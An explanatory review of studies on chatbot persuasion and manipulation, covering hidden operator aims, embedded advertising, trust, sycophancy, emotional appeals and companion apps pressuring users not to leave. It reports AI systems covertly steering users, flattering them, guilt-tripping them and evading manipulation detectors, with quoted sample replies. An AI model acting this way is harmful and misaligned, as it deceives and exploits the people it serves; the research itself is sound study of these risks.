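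The result doesn't show that tactics are useless. The chatbot with only a hidden objective could still use tactics it had learned in training, so the study compared choosing its own tactics with being given a list. With 233 people spread over six groups, the study could also have missed a modest difference. Judging by people's ratings of the options, the effect seemed somewhat larger with the list in the financial scenarios, but smaller with it in the emotional ones. The list also seemed to make the manipulation easier to notice. In the financial scenarios, 28.9% of participants whose chatbot had the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those whose chatbot had only the objective.

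The study also does not show that the harmful objective was effective because it was hidden. The neutral chatbot differed from the others both in its objective and in having nothing to conceal. Isolating the effect of concealment would require another group that talked to a chatbot with the same harmful objective but knew about it.

### Five kinds of hidden incentive

*The Hidden Puppet Master* sorts the hidden aims a chatbot's operator could have into five kinds: making people dependent on the chatbot, putting productivity ahead of their well-being, extracting personal data, selling them something, and shaping their opinions. The taxonomy, called PUPPET, identifies manipulation by how hidden the influence is, which weaknesses it exploits, and how closely it targets the individual. It treats the morality of the influence separately, based on who benefits, how vulnerable the person is, whether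 they can undo the decision, and how much power each side has.

The researchers used it to design an experiment with 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?", and discussed it with GPT-4o. In some conversations the model had a harmful hidden aim, such as promoting high-risk investments. In others it had a hidden aim meant to benefit the user, or no hidden aim. The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the model had a harmful aim.

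Beliefs moved by an average of 15.7 points on a 0 to 100 scale, but this figure isn't comparable to the percentage-point shifts in other experiments. It ignores direction, so someone who moved 15 points away from the model's aim counts as much as someone who moved 15 points towards it. It also includes people who talked to a model without a hidden aim.

The study's more useful finding is that automated detectors of manipulation were poor at predicting how much people's beliefs changed. The researchers scored every conversation using prompts from four existing detection systems. Only one of the nine scores, an overall rating of persuasiveness, correlated significantly with belief change, and the correlation was just 0.14. The scores for particular tactics or truthfulness had almost no relationship to how much someone's belief changed.

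This may be partly because tactics are hard to label. Two trained annotators chose the same label for only 55% of the messages they both read. But language models did better when asked to predict the person's final rating from the conversation and the initial rating. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes in rating was between 0.38 and 0.46. The transcripts therefore contain some information about influence that a search for manipulative tactics misses.

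### Advertisements inside the answer

Promoting products is the hidden aim that companies have the most obvious reason to give an AI system. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that inferred users' interests from what they typed and worked a suitable product into its answers. They asked 179 people to do ordinary tasks with one of three versions: one without advertisements, one with unlabelled advertisements and one with labelled advertisements.

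Participants rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without any, even though adding advertisements made the chatbot slightly worse on some standard tests. When the advertisements were labelled, participants found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. But about half the people shown labels didn't notice any advertisements.

In an account republished by Inside Retail, two of the researchers give the example of a chatbot that recommends a particular calorie-tracking app to someone who asks for a diet and exercise plan. They report that many participants said the chatbot had affected their decisions. This is weak evidence that it did, because people are often wrong about what influenced them. They also note that OpenAI has begun to put advertisements in ChatGPT but has said they won't alter the chatbot's replies. If that holds, the advertisements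 will be more like ones printed beside a newspaper article than ones written into it.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured the choices of 2,012 people who regularly read e-books. Each person picked a book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five models. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored one 20% of the time.

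| How the sponsored books were promoted | People who chose one |
|---|---|
| Near the top of the search results | 22.4% |
| First in the chatbot's list, described neutrally | 26.8% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

Listing sponsored books first had little effect, but having a chatbot argue for them nearly tripled the share of people who chose one. Hiding the persuasion made it less effective, probably because a chatbot that has to seem impartial can't promote the books very strongly. When the chatbot didn't have to hide its persuasion, only 22% of people reported any bias, even though it openly promoted some books and persuaded most users.

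### Does disclosure remove the effect or only the wrong?

In the book experiment, the labels and warning reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The published standard errors suggest the true change could be anything from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of about one. Even a 12-point drop would leave most of the chatbot's influence in place.

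The labels may still have worked. If hiding an aim wrongs people because they can't take it into account, telling them removes that wrong even if they make the same choice. Someone who knows that a publisher paid for a thriller to be recommended may still correctly think she would enjoy it.

But people have to notice a disclosure and understand what it means for them. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. Salvi and colleagues then told them which books had been sponsored and let them decide again. In the groups where a chatbot had tried to persuade them, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points from about a third, a net loss of roughly one in seven. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels, so the labels had apparently not conveyed something that mattered to some of their decisions.

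A far more detailed disclosure had a much larger effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that explains a chatbot's manipulative tactics while the conversation is happening. All 488 participants talked to a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, adapted from the PUPPET experiment, and about half also had the interface. After the chatbot's third reply, the interface warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative and marked the replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on a reply highlighted the relevant words, named the tactic, and explained how it might work on the reader and which hidden aim it might serve.

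People moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting when they didn't have the interface, and 3.3 points (78% less) when they did. Those with the interface also thought the advice was more biased and the chatbot less ethical. Yet only 4.6% of their messages challenged its motives, while 28.4% disputed what it had said and 40.5% offered no resistance.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to show exactly why one disclosure worked so much better, but a likely reason is that the disclosures gave people different information. A "Sponsored" label shows that somebody paid, but the book may still be good. The interface showed people that the chatbot was manipulating them towards something harmful, which is a strong reason to reject its advice. It also revealed what the researchers were interested in, so some participants may have been reluctant to report that a chatbot had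 changed their mind just after reading how it was trying to.

Smith and colleagues didn't test the interface on a chatbot that gave good advice. People might have rejected that advice too, which would mean the interface made them suspicious in general instead of helping them tell good advice from bad. A fairer test would include honest chatbots and some false alarms.

Disclosing a chatbot's aim also doesn't correct its false claims. Omar knows that the dealer's chatbot is meant to sell him the car, but he still doesn't know about the other three owners or the crash. Knowing the aim gives him a reason to check, which helps only if he has the time and can find the records.

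The interface displayed the tactic and aim that the researchers had the chatbot choose when planning each reply. Identifying tactics from the text alone was much less reliable. Two of the researchers agreed only moderately (kappa between 0.35 and 0.49), and a language model hardly agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11). A company that wanted to hide its chatbot's aim would not publish the chatbot's plans, so for now this kind of disclosure depends on the operator's cooperation or on a regulator that can demand access.

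## Trust as a channel of influence

A person who can't check a chatbot's claims or see whose interests it serves has to decide how far to trust it. Trusting someone means being willing to depend on them even though you could end up worse off. A patient who takes a pill on her doctor's word is trusting the doctor in this sense, because the pill might be the wrong one.

Competence trust is the expectation that someone knows what they are talking about, while emotional trust is the sense that they care about you. You can have one without the other. You might accept a greedy surgeon's diagnosis but not his advice to have an expensive operation, or be sure that your mother means well but ignore her views on tax.

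Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behavior. People often rely on advice they don't much trust because they have nothing better.

### How trust changes minds

Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot whether she can claim a tax relief, and it tells her she can. Before asking, she thought there was a 50% chance that she could. If she claims wrongly, she will pay a £100 penalty. Looking up the rules would take half an hour, which she values at £20.

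How strongly she should believe the answer depends on how much she trusts the chatbot. If she thinks it gets such questions right nine times out of ten, she should be 90% sure that she qualifies. If she thinks it is right six times out of ten, the same answer should make her only 60% sure.

Trust also affects whether Ruth checks the answer. If she is 90% sure it's right, the expected penalty for claiming is £10, so half an hour of reading isn't worth it. At 60%, the expected penalty rises to £40, which makes the reading worthwhile. Trusting the chatbot saves her time, but it also means she won't find out if the answer was wrong.

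She may also tell the chatbot more. If she mentions undeclared cash jobs, it can give her better advice, but its operator can also use this information to tailor later messages to her. A chatbot's manner can affect how people talk about themselves. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Komura and Nomura compared two styles of dialogue. They found differences in some features of the language people used to disclose things, but not in most other measures.

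Ruth's reasoning is sound. If the chatbot is right nine times out of ten, she does well to rely on it. But if it is right only six times out of ten and she believes it is nine, she skips a check that was worth making. Trust is reasonable when it matches reliability, so she needs evidence of how reliable the chatbot is, most obviously its record.

### Learning from an advisor's mistakes

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn from such a record. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor and answered those five again. In the first two experiments, with 251 students, the advisor was GPT-4.5. The researchers told it to argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth it always disagreed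 with the student, and was right half the time.

In one experiment the students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and in the other they never did. The table shows how many adopted the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Advisor's record so far | Students learned the answers | Students never learned them |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
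| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Students received advice on four questions, then on a fifth that they felt unsure about. Those who never learned the answers to the first four followed an advisor that had been wrong every time as readily as one that had been right every time. Those who did learn the answers became warier, but most still followed the advisor that had always been wrong. The researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched answers by chance.

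A third experiment randomly assigned which of its 420 students learned the answers. This time the advisor ended by arguing against something the student correctly and confidently believed. Among students who had learned the answers, 67% gave in to an advisor with a perfect record and 21% to one that had always been wrong. Among those who hadn't, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

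It was reasonable for the students to trust the model at first. On their own, they had answered only about half of the questions correctly, no better than guessing between two options, and GPT-4.5 could have answered correctly if the researchers had let it. Without feedback, the students also had little to learn from. Following the model's advice after four known errors is harder to defend, because when there are only two options, an advisor that is always wrong still shows you which answer is right.

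The students' opinions of the advisor didn't fully determine what they did. Those who had seen it fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% took its advice. They couldn't tell why it kept failing, and thought honest error was about as likely as the advisor having been instructed to mislead them. A user in that position might excuse deliberate deception as a series of honest mistakes.

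### True answers, false answers and human advisors

People had some ability to resist false answers. Across all four experiments, when a model disagreed with them on the first question, they accepted its answer 82% of the time if it was true and 60% if it was false. By the last question, the figures were 81% and 78%. It is unclear whether experience made people less discerning, because the last questions in the first two experiments were also the ones that participants knew least about. Jones and colleagues estimate that people who were 90% sure of their own view were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a true answer than a false one, while the difference was about one point for people who were 50% sure. People usually ask chatbots about things they don't know, which is where they are least able to spot a false answer.

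The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, who were other participants recruited online. The 263 people receiving advice learned the correct answer after each conversation. They ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with the human advisors 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the advisor argued for what the person already thought. In first conversations where the person and the advisor initially disagreed, the person came to agree with the model 83% of the time and with the human advisor 50% of the time.

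A good record helped only the model. In the last conversation, 90% of people sided with a model that had always been right, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%. One likely reason is that the humans often couldn't explain the answers they were defending. Even when they argued for the truth, they made false statements (for example, that Everest is less than a mile high) in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the models.

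Jones and colleagues wondered whether earlier studies had underestimated AI persuasion because participants had never used the chatbot before. They found little sign of this, because trust in the models was high from the start and fell when people saw errors. But five short conversations in one sitting may not show what happens over months, and the participants earned nothing extra for being right.

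### What makes a chatbot seem trustworthy

When people have no track record to judge by, they rely on other cues. Claimed expertise suggests competence. The rapport-building habits that El-Sayed and colleagues list, such as flattery and mirroring, suggest that the speaker cares, as do remarks like "I was thinking about what you said". Between people, these cues carry some information. A busy colleague who remembers your daughter's exam has given you some of their limited attention. A chatbot can remember such details for a million users with almost no effort, so the cue is much weaker evidence that anyone cares about their interests.

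The evidence that these features work is limited. Jones and colleagues found that when a model disagreed with someone, the odds of persuading them were 1.5 times as high if it flattered them, and 2.5 times as high if it did so in its opening message. Appeals to authority were rare and were associated with failure to persuade. But the researchers didn't randomly assign either tactic, and a model may simply flatter people who already seem willing to agree. GPT-5 was also highly persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

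In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) randomly assigned the assistant's manner. Their 407 British participants read about a fictional city, Harborview, that planned to build automatic flood barriers. Experts recommended setting aside a budget for the risks, which would leave less for other services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant running on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

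All four versions of the assistant used the same counterarguments. One was plain. A warm version added greetings, praise and emojis. A contextualised version mentioned the participant's job, studies or hobbies and drew analogies from them, so a gardener might read about flood risk in terms of drainage. The last version combined the warm and contextualised styles.

The plain assistant was the most persuasive. When the assistant added only warmth or only contextualisation, people's confidence in the experts fell by about seven points less on average than with the plain version. The version with both was 3.6 points less persuasive than the plain one, but that difference could be due to chance. The additions may have distracted people or looked like salesmanship, but they also changed the answers' length and readability, and the researchers couldn't separate these effects.

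Neither feature detectably changed either kind of trust. The two versions without added warmth may already have been friendly enough, since participants rated their warmth 4.5 out of 7 on average. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an earlier study by the same three researchers, suggests that warmth makes people more willing to accept a chatbot's answer mainly when they are uncertain. In Harborview, a wrong decision had no consequences for participants, so they may not have worried much about being wrong.

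### When the two kinds of trust point in opposite directions

Yazan and colleagues also tested whether trust predicted persuasion, which they measured as how far a person's confidence in the experts fell from start to finish. People with higher competence trust moved further towards the assistant, by 0.20 standard deviations for each standard deviation of trust, while people with higher emotional trust moved less, by the same amount.

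Each figure is an estimate of the effect of one kind of trust with the other held fixed, so the figures don't necessarily show that a caring manner backfires. The two kinds of trust were closely correlated, at about 0.77. On these estimates, someone who scored one standard deviation above average on both would be persuaded about as much as an average person. The people who were persuaded most thought the assistant was more competent than caring. The researchers suggest that people may defer less to an advisor who seems warm but not very able.

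Participants answered the trust questions after making their final decision, so the decision could also have influenced how much trust they reported. Someone who has just abandoned the experts' view has a reason to convince herself that the assistant was reliable.

People's decisions hardly depended on the assistant's manner. Of those who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% rejected it after the conversation, depending on which of the four versions they talked to. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. Every participant talked to some version of the assistant, so the experiment can't show how many would have changed their minds after thinking again on their own. Trust in the assistant's competence predicted whether people followed it, but emotional trust did not. People who said they knew a lot about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but followed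 it more.

### How training on approval produces sycophancy

Sycophancy is the cue for trust that researchers have studied most closely. Like an overconfident tone, it can arise because the people who rate a model's replies reward it. Suppose someone asks a model whether to leave her job and open a café. One draft reply praises her courage, and another points out that her budget leaves out rent. The raters may not read the budget closely, and some will choose the reply that feels kinder. If raters prefer the praise even slightly more often than not, training makes praise more likely. Ratings from users have the same problem, because she will rate the reply before she discovers the missing rent.

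*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* reports that earlier research traces sycophancy partly to such preferences. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in 11 models using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writers of all these posts to be in the wrong, but on average the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. In an example reported by The Decoder, a technology news site, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o answered, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable".

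### What sycophancy does to people's judgement

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that was either sycophantic or critical. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored, on scales from 1 to 7, when the replies were sycophantic rather than critical.

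| Experiment | Felt they were in the right | Willing to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's style | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying its stated source | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People also wrote letters to the other party. Those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault in 75% of their letters, compared with 50% for those who had received endorsement. Yet participants trusted the sycophantic model's ability and integrity 6% to 9% more, and were about 13% more inclined to use it again.

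The higher trust may not explain why their judgement changed. In the second experiment, the researchers told some people that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its endorsement influenced them just as much. A friendly, human-like style made no difference to their judgement either. They may have been responding to the content, since the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. But people who saw the advisor as more objective were more strongly affected, so trust in its objectivity may still matter. Some described the sycophantic model as "fair" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view.

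None of the three experiments included a neutral reply or a group that received no advice. The gap between the groups could therefore come from flattery making people more self-righteous, criticism making them more contrite, or both. The difference in trust could likewise come from either kind of reply. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary assistant with two sycophantic versions and an "objective" one. Users trusted the objective version less than the ordinary one (3.73 compared with 4.26), but their trust in the sycophantic versions did not differ significantly from their trust in the ordinary one. This suggests that bluntness lowers trust in a chatbot more than extra flattery raises it.

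### Sycophantic advice compared with no advice

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 participants make decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and then either talked to a chatbot before deciding or decided without advice.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but it brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected it to push people further in the direction they already favoured. Even a lopsided reply can contain a point that the user hadn't considered, and on questions with a correct answer the chatbot made people more accurate. Instructing the chatbot to be more sycophantic weakened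 the convergence but did not push people further apart than having no advice.

These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, because a sycophantic reply can be worse than a candid one and still be better than none. The effect may also depend on what the reply leaves out. An explanation of risk can help someone dividing her savings even if it comes with compliments. But someone angry with her sister mainly needs to hear the sister's side, which a sycophantic model tends to omit.

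The two teams disagree more directly about what users want. Cheng and colleagues argue that users' preference for sycophancy leaves companies little reason to reduce it. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people considered the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. Their tests of 54 other models showed no clear trend towards greater sycophancy. The subject of the conversation may explain part of the difference. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) looked at personal dilemmas and found that most people who had a choice picked a sycophantic AI over more balanced ones. They chose it because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

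People can recognise sycophancy when it is heavy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants gave chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic much higher ratings for uncritical agreement and obsequiousness than they gave restrained ones, and somewhat higher ratings for excitement. The milder sycophancy of ordinary chatbots is probably harder to notice, especially for people who think they are right.

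### Is simulated care a deception?

El-Sayed and colleagues' warning about AI friends could be extended to rapport in general. A chatbot might write "I'm so glad you told me", which normally expresses a feeling. If the chatbot feels nothing but the user comes to believe that it cares, its words have misled her. By this argument, building rapport is deceptive even if every piece of advice is sound.

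One reply is that users may know they are talking to an AI and respond emotionally without being deceived, as people do when they cry at a film. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, 94% of the people who had talked to the model correctly said afterwards that it was an AI. Some were probably guessing, since 53% of those who had talked to a human also said it was an AI. But a lonely user could know that a chatbot is a program and still half believe that it misses her when she logs off. Jones and colleagues didn't ask whether participants believed the model had feelings for them.

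Emotional trust also involves more than a belief about feelings, because someone who feels cared for expects the other party to look after her interests. A tired nurse who feels nothing for a patient can still meet that expectation by watching him carefully all night. A chatbot could meet it too, if its developers built it to put the user first. But if the chatbot on Omar's comparison site tells him "I'm looking out for you" while favouring cars that earn a commission, it deceives him even if he knows it has no feelings.

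The reply therefore works better for some kinds of warmth than for others. "That sounds like a hard week" can be a fair comment on what the user has described, whether a person or an AI writes it, but an AI that writes "I was worried about you all night" is describing something that didn't happen.

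## Emotion as a channel of influence

An emotional appeal is an attempt to change what somebody believes or does by changing how they feel. This can help people reason well. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has chest pain spreading down his left arm. If it replies that he may be having a heart attack and should call an ambulance, the reply will frighten him, but he has good reason to be frightened.

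### When a feeling fits

Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) gives an account of manipulation that applies a fittingness test to emotions. An appeal to fear is not manipulative by this test if the danger is real and the fear is in proportion to it. The test applies in the same way to guilt, anger and hope.

An emotion can be inappropriate because it rests on a false belief or because it is the wrong emotion for the facts. In one of Noggle's examples, Mary has to cancel a picnic, and Paul tries to make Peter angry with her when Peter only has reason to be disappointed. Even a reasonable emotion can be inappropriate if it draws attention to something that has no bearing on the decision. Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill of a real danger that her employer may lay people off, because she is easier to bully when she is anxious.

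The warning about chest pain meets every criterion. Suppose instead that a travel company's chatbot tells a customer that a fare will go up at midnight, when it won't. Her worry about missing the fare rests on a false belief, so the appeal is manipulative. The same message would be acceptable if the fare were going up at midnight.

The test gives no clear answer when people disagree about how strong a feeling should be. Suppose a pill raises the risk of a blood clot from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. A chatbot can truthfully write that the pill doubles the risk of a dangerous clot. Some concern about one extra clot per 10,000 people is appropriate, but nobody can say exactly how much. Extreme cases are easier to judge. In an example from the LibreTexts textbook chapter *Legitimate Appeals to Emotion*, anger is appropriate towards someone who has badly abused a subordinate, but not towards someone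 who is three minutes late because they stopped to help at an accident.

Politics is particularly difficult because the disagreement is often about what to fear. Supporters of live facial recognition worry more about terrorists, and opponents worry more about surveillance. Anyone who calls one side's warnings exaggerated is partly taking the other side. Appeals to guilt raise a similar problem because deciding whether they are manipulative requires a moral judgement. Noggle points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative if what they plan to do is seriously immoral.

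### Different emotions, different effects

Noggle adopts the philosopher Ronald de Sousa's idea that emotions direct attention. Fear makes people notice an approaching tornado and ignore almost everything else. A feeling can therefore change a decision by changing which facts a person thinks about, without adding any information.

Guilt can lead people to comply with a demand because it draws their attention to someone they may have hurt, and they want to make amends. Anger draws their attention to whoever is making the demand, and people who feel that somebody is restricting their freedom often push back, for example by arguing. Psychologists call this reactance. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) base both predictions on earlier research in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They add that guilt usually arises between people who are already close, so a chatbot may struggle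 to make a new user feel guilty.

### Telling a model to manipulate

The Google DeepMind experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, on public policy, investment and health supplements, also tested whether a model persuades people better when it uses manipulative tactics. The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups:

- One group talked to Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, which had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative cues to achieve it.
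- Another talked to the same model with only the covert goal and an instruction not to deceive or invent misinformation.
- The control group read static cards that argued for one side.

The researchers looked for eight cues, which they chose from El-Sayed and colleagues' map with the help of outside experts:

- Appeals to guilt, which make someone feel that they have done wrong or would do wrong by not acting.
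- Appeals to fear, which exaggerate a real danger or invent one.
- Othering and maligning, which set "us" against "them" or unfairly blame a group.
- Doubt in the environment, which undermines trust in the people and institutions around someone, such as the news media.
- Doubt in the user's perception, which includes gaslighting.
- False promises of a reward that is very unlikely to arrive.
- Social conformity pressure.
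- False urgency or scarcity.

The definition of an appeal to fear includes the fittingness test, since it requires an exaggerated or invented danger. The definition of an appeal to guilt has no such requirement, so a model that truthfully tells someone their plan would hurt a neighbour could count as manipulative, even though the guilt might be deserved.

### More manipulation, but often no more persuasion

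Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity and efficacy separately. Propensity is how often the model uses manipulative cues, a proxy for process harm. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or actions change, a proxy for outcome harm.

The researchers measured propensity only in the public policy experiments, where another language model judged every reply. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the persuading model was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. Fear, maligning and guilt were the most common cues. Each conversation had at least five exchanges, so the share of conversations containing a cue would be higher. If cues occurred independently in each reply, about 84% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one with the instruction, and about 37% with only the covert goal. The true figures are probably lower, because cues tend to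 cluster in the same conversations.

The table shows what happened to people's beliefs and actions, with flipped and strengthened beliefs counted as before.

| Outcome | Told to use cues | Covert goal only | Read cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: agreed to donate | 15% | 15% | 12% |
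| Investment: preference flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Investment: preference strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Investment: staked a bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: preference flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: preference strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: gave up money for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

On public policy, the instruction more than tripled the share of manipulative replies but had no detectable effect on any outcome. Similarly, Sabour and colleagues found that adding a list of psychological strategies had no detectable effect beyond that of a harmful hidden objective.

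The instruction did change some beliefs about investments and health. For example, the share of people who switched their preferred supplement rose from 41% to 55%. But nobody measured the cues in those conversations, so it's unclear whether manipulation was responsible. In the health experiments, participants also rated the instructed model as more knowledgeable (3.3 out of 5, compared with 2.8) and more helpful (3.2 compared with 2.7). The researchers suspect that safety training made the model stilted on health topics. Telling it to use a range of tactics may simply have made its conversation livelier. The instructed model may also have been less truthful, if only the other version was told not to deceive.

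Even where the instruction changed beliefs, it didn't detectably change behavior. The two groups that talked to the model didn't differ on any measure of commitment or spending.

### Which cues went with a change of mind

Akbulut and colleagues also found that people were less likely to change their beliefs or act as the model encouraged in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. People were more likely to change their beliefs in conversations where it maligned others or cast doubt on the person's environment.

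This could mean that people resist fear and guilt because they recognise them as pressure, while an attack on a third party gives them less reason to feel defensive. But the model's cues weren't randomly assigned. It might use guilt only after someone has rejected its arguments, in which case the resistance would cause the guilt trip. Similarly, people who complain about biased newspapers may prompt the model to agree with them, and may also be easier to persuade.

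Some of the correlations may also be due to chance. Eight cues and four outcomes give up to 32 correlations, and at the usual threshold one or two would look significant even if the cues were unrelated to the outcomes. The researchers left out the rarest cues but didn't correct for the number of tests. They present these results as exploratory, and they revised an earlier version after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

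The correlations also depend on the model that judged the replies. It agreed with experts 94.8% of the time on clear examples, but with human raters only 57.3% of the time on a set of difficult cases. On a small sample of these difficult cases, experts also agreed little with the judge or with laypeople, scoring 0.15 and −0.05 respectively on a kappa-like scale where 0 means no better than chance. A judge that mislabels borderline replies could hide a real relationship between a cue and its effect.

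The large difference in propensity is more reliable, since the same judge rated both groups. The team also had the model talk to simulated users. The judge found manipulative cues in 64.5% of replies when the model was told to manipulate, 22.3% when it had only a covert goal, and 1.9% when it was simply helping the user decide. The 1.9% figure suggests that the judge rarely flags ordinary help as manipulation. The difference between 1.9% and 22.3% suggests that a covert goal is enough to make a model more manipulative, even if nobody asks it to manipulate.

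The efficacy measures, like other measures of opinion change, can't distinguish persuasion from manipulation. When the model was given only a covert goal, more than 90% of its replies on public policy contained none of the eight cues, but it still won over 46% of its opponents. Ordinary argument could account for much of this change.

### Topics and countries

Compared with the cards, the model's effects were largest on investments, smaller on policy, and smallest on health. A company that tested its model only on health might conclude that it was no more persuasive than the cards and release it as a financial adviser.

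Results for Indian participants differed from those for British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between Britain and the United States showed no clear difference. On health and policy, Indian participants were more willing to commit themselves or spend money, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less often. Measuring only beliefs would have underestimated the effect on Indian participants.

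These differences don't show that Indians are easier for an AI system to manipulate. The comparisons combined all three groups, including the people who only read cards, so the differences may reflect how readily people respond to any one-sided case. The policies also differed, with Indians discussing farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and the rights of gig workers, and British participants discussing private school fees, high-speed rail and facial recognition. Still, the differences are a good reason not to assume that the results of a safety test in one country apply in another.

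### When a companion won't say goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. Many of these apps earn money from advertisements, subscriptions or paid extras, so they benefit when people keep talking. De Freitas and colleagues studied what these chatbots do when a user tries to leave.

The researchers first checked how often people say goodbye to a chatbot. In three sets of conversations, people did so between 11.5% and 23.2% of the time, and more often in longer conversations. The researchers then had GPT-4o play a user on six apps and send a goodbye message after four exchanges. They collected 200 replies per app, and two of the researchers checked whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

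| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average is 37.4% for the first five apps, or 31% if Flourish, an app focused on well-being, is included. If users of those five apps say goodbye about as often as people in the three sets of conversations, roughly 4% to 9% of all their conversations would include a manipulative farewell.

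The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to suffer from the user's absence, demanding an answer, and hinting that the user would miss out on something. Some chatbots role-played physically stopping the user from leaving.

The audit doesn't show that the companies designed these replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chose from popular characters. Users create many of the characters on Character.ai, so a boyfriend character may be possessive because someone wrote him that way. De Freitas and colleagues say it is unclear whether the replies come from developers' instructions or from training. Flourish does show that a companion app can let users leave without pressuring them to stay.

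### What the tactics gain and what they cost

To measure the effect of these replies, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 Americans talk to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie sent one of six replies at random, and participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these replies, attributed to a fictional app, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines the results of the two experiments.

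| Jessie's reply | Extra time | Extra messages | Would quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| "No, you're not going", while grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
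| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

(The neutral goodbye was warmer in the first experiment than in the second.)

All five tactics kept people talking longer. The largest gain was about three messages and 80 seconds. The researchers describe it as up to 14 times as many messages, a ratio that is high because the comparison group sent almost none.

The risks to the company varied much more. Replies that described grabbing the user's arm or pleaded with the user made people far more likely to say they would quit the app and criticise it to others. The average rating of whether the company deserved to be sued rose from 17 out of 100 for the neutral goodbye to 37 for the arm-grabbing reply. One participant in the conversation experiment posted Jessie's farewell on Reddit, where others described similar replies as clingy and possessive.

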